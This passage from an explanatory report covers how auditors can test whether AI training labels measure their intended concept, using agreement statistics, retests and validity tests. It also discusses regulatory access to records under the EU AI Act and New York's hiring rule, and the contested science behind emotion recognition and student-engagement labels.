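Auditors cannot detect a badly chosen target from an impact ratio. New York could keep the impact ratio calculation and also require employers to state what the training label records and what evidence links it to job performance. This would cost more, mostly because of collecting the evidence, but auditors could check employers' statements against data. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give much of this explanation, but it does not expressly require that evidence.

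### Who may see the records?

The AI Act and New York's rule give different people access to different things.

| Reader | AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The full technical documentation | The published audit, and more if the city investigates |
| Outside auditor | The documentation, if the system needs an independent assessment | Data on applicants and outcomes |
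| Affected person | An explanation of certain decisions, but not the training labels | Advance notice, including what the software assesses |
| Public | Basic details of many systems in an EU database | A summary of the selection rates and impact ratios |

Under the AI Act, few systems that are high-risk because of their purpose will have an outside auditor. The European Union notes in the amending law that, of these systems, only biometric ones such as emotion recognition can currently require an independent assessment. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring tools will assess their own products, so a regulator may be the first outsider to see how they labelled their data.

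National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also obtain the documentation if they need it for their work. Under the amended Act, they ask the authority that supervises the system for it, and that authority must get it from the provider if necessary. The EU's AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its inspectors may copy records, question staff and record their answers, which could help them reconstruct a choice of target that nobody wrote down.

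In the United States, a lawsuit can reveal records that no rule requires a company to publish. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its software. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law. Bana nevertheless expects hiring companies to bear most of the legal risk. These companies may not know what the software learned to predict unless their vendor contracts give them access to that information.

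The public has the least access. Ragnedda and Ruiu point to a British standard under which public bodies publish the rationale, data and risks of their algorithmic tools, but private companies can usually keep such details confidential. Public funding does not guarantee openness either. iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded project that tested automated lie detection on travellers. According to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*, the EU's highest court denied access to documents about the project in 2023 to protect commercial interests.

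## How can an auditor test whether labels measure the concept?

An auditor who has a dataset's raw labels can quickly calculate how often the annotators agreed, without knowing the subject or having a definition of the concept. But agreement can't show that the labels are valid. To test that, the auditor has to compare the labels with something outside the dataset, such as the written definition, an expert's judgement or a later event.

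### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the newspaper's editors put together a test batch of 100 comments. Ana and Tom both mark the same 45 abusive and another 45 not abusive. Of the other ten, Ana alone marks five abusive and Tom alone marks five. They agree on 90% of the comments, but two people who each marked half the comments abusive at random would still agree on about 50%.

Cohen's kappa, a measure dating from 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, gives the formula:

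κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Ana and Tom each mark 50 of the 100 comments abusive. By chance, they would both mark a comment abusive 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both mark it harmless another 25%, so P_e is 0.5. Since P_o is 0.9, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

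A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often describe scores on a scale from "poor" to "almost perfect", but they disagree about the cutoffs. James also wants them to report a confidence interval. With only 100 comments, the 95% interval for Ana and Tom runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.92.

Now suppose that 15 of the 45 comments Ana and Tom both marked abusive are friendly swearing, such as "Brilliant piece, you clever bastard". The newspaper's definition excludes them because they don't insult, threaten or demean anyone. Kappa is still 0.8, but a third of the comments they agreed were abusive are mislabelled. Kappa is calculated only from the two annotators' answers, so a mistake they share counts as agreement.

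Kappa also depends on how common each label is. In the newspaper's 10,000 randomly chosen comments, Ana and Tom agreed 95% of the time, more often than in the test batch. Most of these comments are harmless, so they would often agree by chance. If each of them marked half of the 500 disputed comments abusive, each marked 5.5% of all the comments abusive. Chance alone would then produce 89.6% agreement, and kappa is only 0.52. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) describes the same effect in labels for types of argument. A related measure was misleadingly low in legal and everyday texts, where one type dominated, even though raw agreement was highest there.

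Gwet's AC1, which statisticians designed for such lopsided data, gives 0.94 for the same 10,000 comments. Seeing only 0.52 or only 0.94 could give an auditor opposite impressions of the labels. It helps to look only at the 800 comments that at least one annotator marked. Both annotators marked 300 of these, or 38%.

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of restriction to test each rule in a set of guidelines separately. Without it, a rule that rarely applies looks clear only because annotators agree that it doesn't apply. If the newspaper's form had recorded which rule each annotator used, the editors might have found the following (the figures are invented, and each comment falls under one rule).

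| Rule | At least one annotator marked it | Both marked it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Slur from the list | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Insult | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The editors could then keep the rules on threats and slurs and rewrite only the rule on insults. Rair and colleagues similarly found that a few of their nine rules caused much of the instability in their data. Their annotators sorted sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit promised, such as lower costs or better safety. Nearly half the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, although the scheme allowed only one label per sentence. Clearer wording cannot fix that overlap if a sentence promises both savings and safety.

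Munir and colleagues point out that teams can also raise agreement by removing annotators or labels that differ from the rest. An auditor should therefore ask for the discarded labels and calculate agreement with and without them.

### Asking the same annotator again

Test-retest reliability is how consistently one person labels the same item on different occasions. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found, as mentioned earlier, that only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported measuring it. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Fifteen did not make clear how long annotators waited before labelling the items again. The wait matters because people may remember their first answers. Two of the 56 papers compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the wait grew.

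Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four tasks, including spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On average, workers gave the same label both times for 74.2% of items, while any two workers agreed on 66.7%. A classifier that matched workers' first answers 80% of the time would have matched them more often than the workers' own second answers did. The researchers had picked items that caused disagreement in the original datasets, so consistency may be higher on ordinary ones.

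They hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would show why annotators differ. If Ana and Tom each stand by their own answers but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views. If neither gives the same answer twice, the comment may be ambiguous or the annotators careless. Two researchers tested this idea by sorting the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their categories had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. But the researchers also disagreed heavily with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so their categories weren't a reliable standard for testing the idea.

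Harvey and colleagues nevertheless recommend retesting to tell ambiguous instructions from subjective judgements. Given this result, an auditor should treat a retest as a clue to the cause and confirm it by asking annotators for their reasons. At the newspaper, the editors could mix 200 old comments into Ana's and Tom's work after two weeks. If the two changed many of their answers, a single label from either of them would be an unreliable basis for training. If they changed few, the editors would still not detect the problem with friendly swearing, because both annotators would mark it abusive again.

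### Separating the sources of disagreement

With enough repeated labels, an auditor can estimate how much each source of variation contributes. The model from Chew and colleagues described earlier splits a label into the item's true value (μ), the item's difficulty (β), the annotator's lasting tendency (ρ) and situational noise (σ). Because labels such as "abusive" are categories and can't be added to an error, the model adds the four parts into a score for how likely the annotator is to label correctly, then converts that score into a probability.

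For tasks with no single truth, the model gives each annotator a separate true value:

μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j)

Here μ(j) is the shared reading of item j, and δ(i, j) is the stable difference in how annotator i reads it. Suppose Ana finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, Tom doesn't, and each would give the same answer next month. In the original model at least one of them is wrong, but in this version both can be right. An error is now a label that the annotator would not endorse on reflection. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) named such differences "human label variation". It uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold.

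Chew and colleagues applied both versions to VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators also explained each label. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told whose it was. The results depended on the definition of an error.

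| Definition of an error | Variation between items | Variation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the one that the group accepted most often | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The annotator later rejects their own label and explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The figures are standard deviations in log-odds, a scale statisticians use for probabilities. In the second row, the model estimates that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own labels, and that an annotator one standard deviation above the typical one rejects about 21%.

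Annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the group's preferred label on sentence pairs where the group accepted more than one label. Yet they were less likely to reject their own labels on those pairs. They seem to have understood the sentences differently and stood by their readings. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single shared truth.

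The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. With only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could produce much of the variation in the second row, even if that person had the same view of the truth as the others. People may also accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut or received the same training, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge. The study also provides little evidence about tiredness or distraction, because nobody labelled a sentence twice. Its two trials are two ways of scoring the same label for error.

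The method is still useful for deciding what to fix. If most of the variation lies between items, the newspaper should clarify its guidelines or show annotators the surrounding thread. If most of it lies between annotators, the editors must decide whose reading they want. To get usable estimates, the newspaper would need more than two annotators, all labelling the same comments and relabelling some of them later.

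### What a majority vote deletes

An auditor can't do any of these calculations if the team kept only the majority label. Suppose three men and two women label 100 comments about women. All five agree that 20 comments are abusive and 60 are harmless. The women mark the remaining 20 abusive and the men mark them harmless, so the majority label for those 20 is "harmless".

A classifier that reproduces every majority label is 100% accurate when tested against those labels, but 80% accurate when tested against the women's own answers. It misses half of the 40 comments they consider abusive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research showing that standard tests overstate performance on subjective tasks because they compare models' outputs with combined labels instead of individual annotators' labels.

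The pattern alone doesn't prove the women right. If the newspaper wants everyone to apply one definition, someone has to check the 20 disputed comments against that definition, and they need each annotator's separate answers to do so.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked for lost views of this kind in judgements about whether content was safe. The researchers modelled the rules that each demographic group seemed to follow and compared them with the rules behind the majority labels. Most groups had rules that picked out items they judged unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The rules of women, White people, graduates and members of Generation Z were closer to the majority's, because each was the largest group in its category. The views that a majority vote removes therefore depend on who was hired, and a team with mostly female annotators may lose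 the men's view.

The direction of the error also varies by group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Labelling a comment as abusive whenever one annotator marked it would correct the first error and worsen the second. An auditor therefore has to compare the final labels with each group's own answers.

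### Five tests of validity

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid, and Jacobs and Wallach brought these distinctions into research on algorithmic fairness. An auditor could test the newspaper's labels for each kind of evidence.

Content validity is how well the labels cover everything in the concept and nothing else. The auditor divides the definition into insults, threats and demeaning remarks, and asks people who know the subject to find 50 clear examples of each among the labelled comments. If 48 of the threats are labelled 1 but only 6 of the demeaning remarks are, the labels leave out part of the concept. The auditor should also read comments labelled 1 and count those that fit no part of the definition, such as the friendly swearing. An auditor can also examine the guidelines. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had people who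 knew the relevant theories rate each label's definition for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory.

Convergent validity is agreement with another measurement of the same concept. For example, a panel of regular readers could see 300 comments in their original threads and rate how abusive each one is. The auditor would then check whether comments with higher ratings are more likely to carry the label 1. Noise in either measurement limits how closely they can match:

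highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the labels have a reliability of 0.8 and the panel's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the two should correlate at only about 0.63 even if they measure exactly the same thing. An auditor who ignores this could blame the labels for the panel's inconsistency.

The second measurement must also be independent of the first, or it may repeat the same mistakes. Harvey and colleagues give the example of researchers who repeated ImageNet's process for choosing and labelling pictures, then tested existing models on the new pictures. Repeating the process can show whether its results are stable, but it is less useful for finding faults in the process itself, since a second search for "canoe" might collect kayaks again.

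Discriminant validity means that the labels do not mainly track some other concept. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) mentions that scores on tests of social intelligence correlate highly with scores on tests of mental alertness. For the newspaper, the obvious other concept is swearing. People often swear when they insult someone, so a correlation between swearing and the label 1 would prove little, and the auditor needs to separate swearing from insults. Suppose two readers apply the full definition, without seeing the labels, and pick out 50 comments of each of four kinds. The table shows how many of each 50 carry the label 1.

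| Kind of comment | With swearing | Without swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 48 | 20 |
| Friendly | 40 | 1 |

On average, an insult raises the chance of the label 1 by 27 percentage points, while swearing raises it by 67, so these labels measure swearing more than insults. An auditor can repeat the comparison for dialect, topic or comment length. The annotator's identity may also influence the labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2019 study of language-understanding datasets in which a model could predict which annotator had produced an example, so the data contained annotators' habits as well as the skill the datasets were meant to test.

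Labels have predictive validity if they predict something the concept should predict. The editors became concerned about abuse because readers stopped commenting, so the auditor could compare readers who received a reply labelled 1 with similar readers who received a reply labelled 0, and check what share of each group posted again within a month. If the shares are similar, the labels may be missing the abuse that drives people away.

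A test of predictive validity needs an outcome that comes from somewhere other than the annotation. Some of Harvey's interviewees instead considered labels valid if they could be used to train an accurate model. That standard is too lenient, because a model could learn to predict Ana's and Tom's labels almost perfectly by flagging every swear word.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the labels. The newspaper could let the classifier hide comments on a random half of its articles for a month, then compare the two halves. The auditor would check how many hidden comments editors restored on appeal, whether some groups of readers lost harmless comments more often, and whether the targets of abuse kept posting. If the results were bad, the auditor would then check the hidden comments against the newspaper's definition of abuse. If the comments fit the definition, the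 harm comes from the newspaper's policy, and better labels will not remove it.

### The Construct Validity Protocol

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tests into a procedure called the Construct Validity Protocol. Psychologists use "construct" to mean a concept that nobody can observe directly. The protocol is for measurements based on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. For instance, researchers may calculate how far a new scientific paper's embedding is from those of earlier papers and call the distance "novelty". The title refers to the habit of naming a convenient number after a concept without checking what the number measures.

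The distance might reflect jargon or a change of topic rather than a new idea. Li and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, training on unlabelled text cannot separate the concept from these other influences. The proof assumes that the hidden causes of a text, such as its novelty, topic and style, are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution. If each cause is drawn as an axis, rotating the axes produces new ones that each mix novelty with topic and style, and the model still fits the text exactly as well. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the text to tell which set of axes is right.

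The protocol has three phases. In the first, researchers define the concept, list its parts, and name the unrelated influences that could distort the score. They also collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the concept. Experts then look at how the measurement ranks these texts and which features seem to drive the scores.

In the second phase, researchers design the measurement to reduce the unrelated influences, for example by replacing names with placeholders. The main new technique is to have a language model rewrite each text without the concept while leaving the topic alone, and then subtract one score from the other:

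adjusted score = score of the original − score of the rewritten text

The rewritten version of a scientific paper would drop the claims to novelty but keep the subject. The subtraction works only if the rewriting removes the concept and nothing else, so the measurement depends partly on what the language model removes as a claim to novelty.

The third phase produces up to five "validity cards", each reporting one kind of evidence.

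| Card | What researchers report |
|---|---|
| Stability | How much the scores change after small, reasonable changes to the method |
| Convergent validity | How well the scores match an independent measurement, and how reliable that measurement is |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | How far the unrelated influences explain the scores, and whether the scores add anything to them |
| Known groups | Whether the scores separate the agreed high and low examples |
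| Predictive evidence | Whether the scores predict later outcomes in the expected direction |

Li and colleagues require at least the stability card and the card on discriminant and incremental validity. For the predictive card, they suggest adding an outcome that the concept should not predict. If the newspaper's labels were also associated with readers posting less in the month before they received an abusive reply, something other than the reply would have to explain it.

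They tried the two required cards on gratitude, using GoEmotions, a large collection of comments that people had labelled with emotions. On one card, eight versions of the measurement gave similar scores for 2,000 comments (0.85, where 1 means identical). On the other, length and style explained only 2% of the variation in the scores, but topic explained 78%. Under the protocol, a figure that high is a warning. Adding the gratitude score to the topic and style features still improved predictions of the human labels, from 0.966 to 0.983 on a metric where guessing scores 0.5.

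The 78% is hard to interpret because the researchers represented topic by the words in each comment, including "thanks", which is how most people express gratitude. A test that treats the concept's own vocabulary as an unrelated influence will flag even a good measurement. The individual mistakes are more informative. One comment that the measurement wrongly scored as grateful thanked someone sarcastically and called them ungrateful, which suggests that the score depends more on the wording than on the feeling.

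Li and colleagues also checked 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed ways to measure social concepts in text.

| Evidence | Papers with none | Papers with some | Papers with full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Reliability or stability | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Convergent validity | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Discriminant validity | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Predictive validity | 13 | 3 | 1 |

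Most of the papers that Li and colleagues audited contained full evidence of reliability, but for each of the three kinds of validity, at most one paper did. Harvey and colleagues found a similar pattern in annotation, where teams usually measure agreement but seldom run formal tests of validity. Li and colleagues' sample was small, and papers may omit checks that their authors carried out. Their audit also didn't have two people rate each paper independently and report their agreement, which they suggest future audits do.

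An auditor of annotated labels can use most of the protocol but needs a different standard of comparison. Li and colleagues often test a score against human labels. When the human labels are themselves in doubt, the auditor needs another source, such as experts who see the full thread. Agreement with human labels is weak evidence in any case. Li and colleagues point out that a toxicity score could correlate well with people's labels because both treat African American English as toxic.

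### Which tests to run first

An auditor with raw labels should start with cheap tests that could make the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. Recover the definition and guidelines, using the tracing procedure described earlier.
2. Compare a random sample of items with the definition. Sample separately from those that all annotators marked, those that none marked, and those on which they disagreed.
3. Calculate agreement for each rule and each group of annotators, before any vote. Include the labels that the team discarded.
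4. Ask the original annotators to label some items again after at least two weeks.
5. Test the likeliest rival concepts by comparing matched items, as with swearing and insults.
6. Compare the labels with an independent measurement and with later events.
7. Try the system on a small scale and record who is harmed by its mistakes.

The auditor reads examples before computing statistics because a small sample can reveal a large fault. If a third of the comments that Ana and Tom both marked abusive are friendly swearing, a random sample of ten of those comments has less than a 2% chance of including no friendly swearing. The retest comes before the comparison with an independent measurement because the auditor can't interpret a low correlation without knowing how noisy the labels are.

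Finding abuse that both annotators missed takes more work. Suppose 2% of the 9,200 comments that both marked harmless are in fact abusive. That is 184 comments, compared with the 300 that both marked abusive. A random sample of 50 from the 9,200 has a 36% chance of containing none of the 184, and a sample of 150 has a 5% chance. The auditor can find more by also checking comments that are likely to be abusive, such as those that readers reported, but should keep these separate from the random sample when estimating how much abuse the labels miss.

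Once the auditor has found a fault, Harvey's five sources of bad labels help to identify the remedy.

An auditor who has only the finished model cannot calculate agreement between annotators, run a retest or find out which labels a vote discarded. The auditor can still write down what the developer says the model detects, then write pairs of comments that differ in one respect and compare their scores. "Brilliant piece, you clever bastard" and "Brilliant piece, you clever man" should both get low scores, while "Rubbish piece, you stupid bastard" and "Rubbish piece, you stupid man" should both get high scores. The auditor can also reword comments without changing their meaning to check whether the scores are stable.

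Invented pairs may differ from what readers post, so the auditor also needs real comments. Experts can judge several hundred of them twice, once for abuse and once for swearing, and the auditor can check which judgement the model's scores predict better. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns this comparison into a formal statistical test, because comparing two correlations gives no principled point at which a model fails. A model fails if it predicts swearing better than abuse. A model that passes could still fail the same test with dialect or topic in place of swearing.

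Even a clear failure doesn't prove the labels are at fault. The model may flag friendly swearing because annotators marked it abusive, or because the training data had too few friendly examples for it to learn the difference. More data of the same kind could fix a shortage of examples but would reinforce a labelling error. To find out which cause applies, the auditor has to ask the developer for the training comments that contain friendly swearing and check their labels.

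## What does a trace of emotion recognition find?

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion to a person based on a photograph, a recording or a piece of writing. The newspaper's editors can reread a comment if they doubt its label, but nobody can check from an old photograph what the person in it felt. Developers therefore depend on a theory of how emotions become visible, and researchers disagree about which theory is right.

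### Three accounts of emotion

According to the basic-emotion account, evolution gave people a small set of emotions, each with a characteristic facial expression. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Supporters expect some variation. For example, an angry person may lower the brows without tightening the lips, or hide the anger behind a polite smile. But supporters still think each emotion has a core expression that reveals it.

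The dimensional account places feelings on continuous scales. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that rates valence (how pleasant a feeling is), arousal (how energetic it is) and dominance (how much control the person has over it). Rage and terror are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they differ mainly in dominance.

On the constructed account, the brain makes each emotion out of bodily sensations, past experience, culture and the situation, so anger has no standard facial expression. An angry person may scowl, laugh or stare blankly, depending on what they are trying to achieve and who is watching.

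A classifier needs a fixed set of answers and something visible to base them on, and the basic-emotion account supplies both. Under the dimensional account, annotators would have to give each face two or three numbers, and under the constructed account they would also need to know the situation. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes Microsoft's description of a tool that scored faces for seven emotions and "neutral", on the understanding that particular expressions communicate these emotions in every culture. Scientists dispute this, but a customer who received a score for anger would not have learned that from the number.

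### From a scowl to "anger"

Developers can get pictures of faces by asking people to pose or by collecting pictures from the web. *EMONET-FACE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. Older datasets such as CK+ and JAFFE contain performed expressions, which are easy to label but not very realistic. AffectNet, a later dataset, has 450,000 pictures from everyday settings, sorted into eight categories.

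A posed face shows what someone believes an emotion looks like. In studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, people asked to pose an emotion made the expected face much more reliably than people who were feeling it. Even professional actors' faces vary when they play a detailed situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors across 13 emotion categories and found moderately consistent and distinctive faces for only fear, happiness and surprise.

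Scraped pictures are more natural, but a developer who crops them to the face removes the situation. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her face takes on a different emotional meaning when the viewer sees the whole picture.

Suppose a scraped photograph shows Nadia scowling at a spreadsheet because she is concentrating. Five annotators see only her face and choose from the eight options in Microsoft's tool, which don't include "concentrating". Three choose anger, one disgust and one neutral, so the photograph is labelled "anger" by majority vote.

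This label records that most of these observers, choosing from these eight words, thought "anger" fitted the picture best, not what Nadia felt. The observers might have answered differently in their own words, since some could have reached "anger" by ruling out the other options. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments in which people called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" when the researchers supplied stories about those states.

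### How often do faces match feelings?

An observer's label is a good proxy for a felt emotion only if people who feel the emotion usually make the expected face, people who don't feel it rarely do, and observers recognize the face. Agreement between annotators is evidence only about how observers read faces.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on people's feelings and on how observers judge emotion from faces, including a 2002 meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants. People very reliably matched posed faces from their own culture with the expected emotions. But in 83 of the 87 studies, participants chose from a fixed list, and only four studies used spontaneous expressions. When people could use their own words, they gave the expected emotion less often. Among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, 65% of answers for a scowling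 face were "anger" and 44% of answers for a smiling face were "happiness", but participants also often answered "anger" for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkled faces.

The link between feelings and faces was weaker still. A meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found the expected face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes. The averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters made a "Duchenne smile", which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is often seen as a sign of real happiness. All 8 did so while interacting with other people.

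Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. They accept that people make the expected expressions more often than chance and that facial movements carry social information. But they object to treating one movement as proof of one emotion, whatever the person's culture or situation.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, reached a similar conclusion. They put the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted facial expression at 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The intensity of the emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30.

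Other researchers read the same figures as support for the basic-emotion account. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols understated the association by leaving out relevant studies, such as those that measured "amusement" instead of "happiness".

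Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an association that matters to a psychologist may be too weak for labelling individuals. Barrett estimated in an announcement by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographed people are angry and 25 of them scowl. Suppose also that 5% of the other 900 scowl because they are concentrating, in pain or facing the sun. (Both the share of angry people and the 5% are invented, since most studies don't report how often people make a face without the emotion.)

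| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not angry | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Angry people are five times as likely as other people to scowl, and the correlation between anger and scowling is about 0.24. But a classifier that labels every scowl "anger" is right about 25 of the 70 people who scowl, or 36%, and misses 75 of the 100 who are angry. If annotators also label every scowl "anger", they will agree perfectly with each other, and the classifier will score 100% against their labels.

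Some basic-emotion researchers, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues in *Debate*, now accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, gaze, touch and body movements. One study in Barrett's review supports this approach, since children in situations likely to anger them raised their voices 42% of the time but scowled only 16%. A commentary summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* similarly proposes measuring voice and body movements along with the face. Looking beyond the face is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a developer whose data consists of cropped faces.

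Larger studies have since found more information in faces than the six-emotion list suggests. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared 45,231 facial reactions to videos, mostly from viewers in North America, Europe and Japan, with what the viewers said they felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, although individuals differed greatly. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of expression had very similar meanings across the cultures it studied. This result is about how people interpret faces, so it supports labels for perceived expressions more than labels for feelings.

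The number of dimensions depends partly on the method. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* explains that the researchers who assembled the 2,185 videos started with 34 emotions from existing theories, searched the web for matching videos, and asked viewers to choose among the same 34. Critics argue that the statistical method applied to the answers tends to recover categories chosen in advance. Before treating the result as evidence for the list, an auditor should therefore check whether viewers could give answers outside it.

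### Comparing observers with the people themselves

Researchers can test observers' labels against self-reports if they have both. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) did this with writing in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, using 1.7 million posts by 146,883 people on TalkLife, a social network where users tag each post with their mood. They selected 16 tags, such as "lonely" and "furious", and ran dictionaries, specialized classifiers and language models on the posts. They counted one kind of error when a program labelled a negative post positive or the reverse, and another when it labelled an emotional post neutral.

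The researchers compared error rates for men and women across 414 combinations of programs and emotion categories. They had fixed their analysis of the dictionaries and specialized classifiers in advance. Those programs had significantly higher error rates for men in all 18 comparisons of overall sentiment, 43 of 45 for broader emotions and 115 of 144 for individual tags. The error rate was never significantly higher for women. The nine language models also made more errors on men's posts, but these models were small enough to run locally, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

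The annotators who labelled the training data could be one cause. To investigate this, the researchers used a separate set of 1,001 event descriptions, each written to illustrate a particular emotion. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and chose from seven emotions.

| How the researchers counted | Errors for men | Errors for women |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator's answer separately | 27.8% | 23.6% |
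| The majority answer | 23.4% | 18.2% |

Majority voting reduced the errors for both groups but did not close the gap. The annotators did not know who had written each text, so the gap need not come from prejudice against men. Men may express emotions less openly in writing, which would make their emotions harder for any reader to identify. On TalkLife, some of the gap could also come from the tags. Men score higher on tests of difficulty in describing feelings, so their tags may be less accurate.

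The gap can distort research and services that rely on these programs. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts by women and 300 of 1,000 posts by men express loneliness. If a program misses 20% of the women's lonely posts and 28% of the men's, it finds 240 and 216, and women appear 11% lonelier. Smirnov and colleagues give the general formula:

apparent difference = (1 − e) ÷ (1 − e − Δ) − 1

Here e is the error rate for women and Δ is the additional error rate for men. The apparent difference exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of programs and tags, and the largest was about 50%. A change in how many men post could therefore look like a change in public mood. A mental-health service that used such a program to find people in distress would be more likely to overlook men than women.

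Self-reports also have problems. Singh and colleagues showed 37 people short virtual-reality videos in a laboratory, a method researchers use to link emotions to signals such as heart rate, and then interviewed them. They found that participants' perceptions, the experiment's design and the suitability of the equipment affected both participants' emotional responses and the labels they gave. A questionnaire with a few fixed options may miss much of this, just as a fixed list limits an observer.

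Such an experiment can produce three different labels for one moment. Suppose a researcher shows a roller-coaster video meant to frighten, so the intended label is "fear". A viewer who loves roller coasters reports "excitement", and an observer who sees wide eyes and an open mouth writes "surprise". Singh and colleagues cite a study that compared these three kinds of label and found self-reports the hardest to predict. A developer who chooses the most predictable target will therefore tend to discard self-reports. Intended labels may be easier to predict simply because every viewer of a video gets the same label.

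Measuring the body doesn't settle which label is right. According to Barrett and colleagues, no known pattern of bodily or brain activity reliably identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. To look for such patterns, researchers also have to decide first when a person is angry, usually by asking the person or by assuming that a certain event causes anger. Self-reports are still the most direct evidence of what someone felt, but an auditor should treat them as a second measurement that can also be wrong.

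### Student engagement

Software that monitors online lessons is often designed to detect engagement, which includes feelings such as interest, behaviour such as staying on task, and mental effort. *OPEN* (Abedi, Safa and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a review of 31 datasets that record students' engagement in online learning. Few of the datasets used a tested psychological scale to define engagement. The table shows how choices made in building these datasets could affect the label for a student who spends ten minutes looking down to take notes.

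| Choice | Range across the 31 datasets | Possible effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels | Observers in 21, students in 7, both in 3 | An observer sees the student looking away; the student reports working hard |
| Time span | From 1 second to 30 minutes | A label for a few seconds may be "disengaged", while a label for the whole lesson may be "engaged" |
| Scale | Categories, ordered levels or numbers | A student between two levels must go into one of them |
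| What counts | One overall level in 14; one or more components in the others | Low on visible attention, high on mental effort |

In every dataset that used observers, the observers watched recordings afterwards. Most recognition methods also rely on video alone, which makes mental effort hard to estimate. The label therefore mainly measures whether someone looks engaged.

*Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model* (Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues, 2025) examines DAiSEE, a public dataset of 9,068 ten-second clips. Ten crowdworkers voted on the level of engagement in each clip, choosing from four levels between very low and very high. The top two levels make up 94% of the labels. If a developer merged those two into "engaged" and the other two into "not engaged", a program that always answered "engaged" would be 94% accurate.

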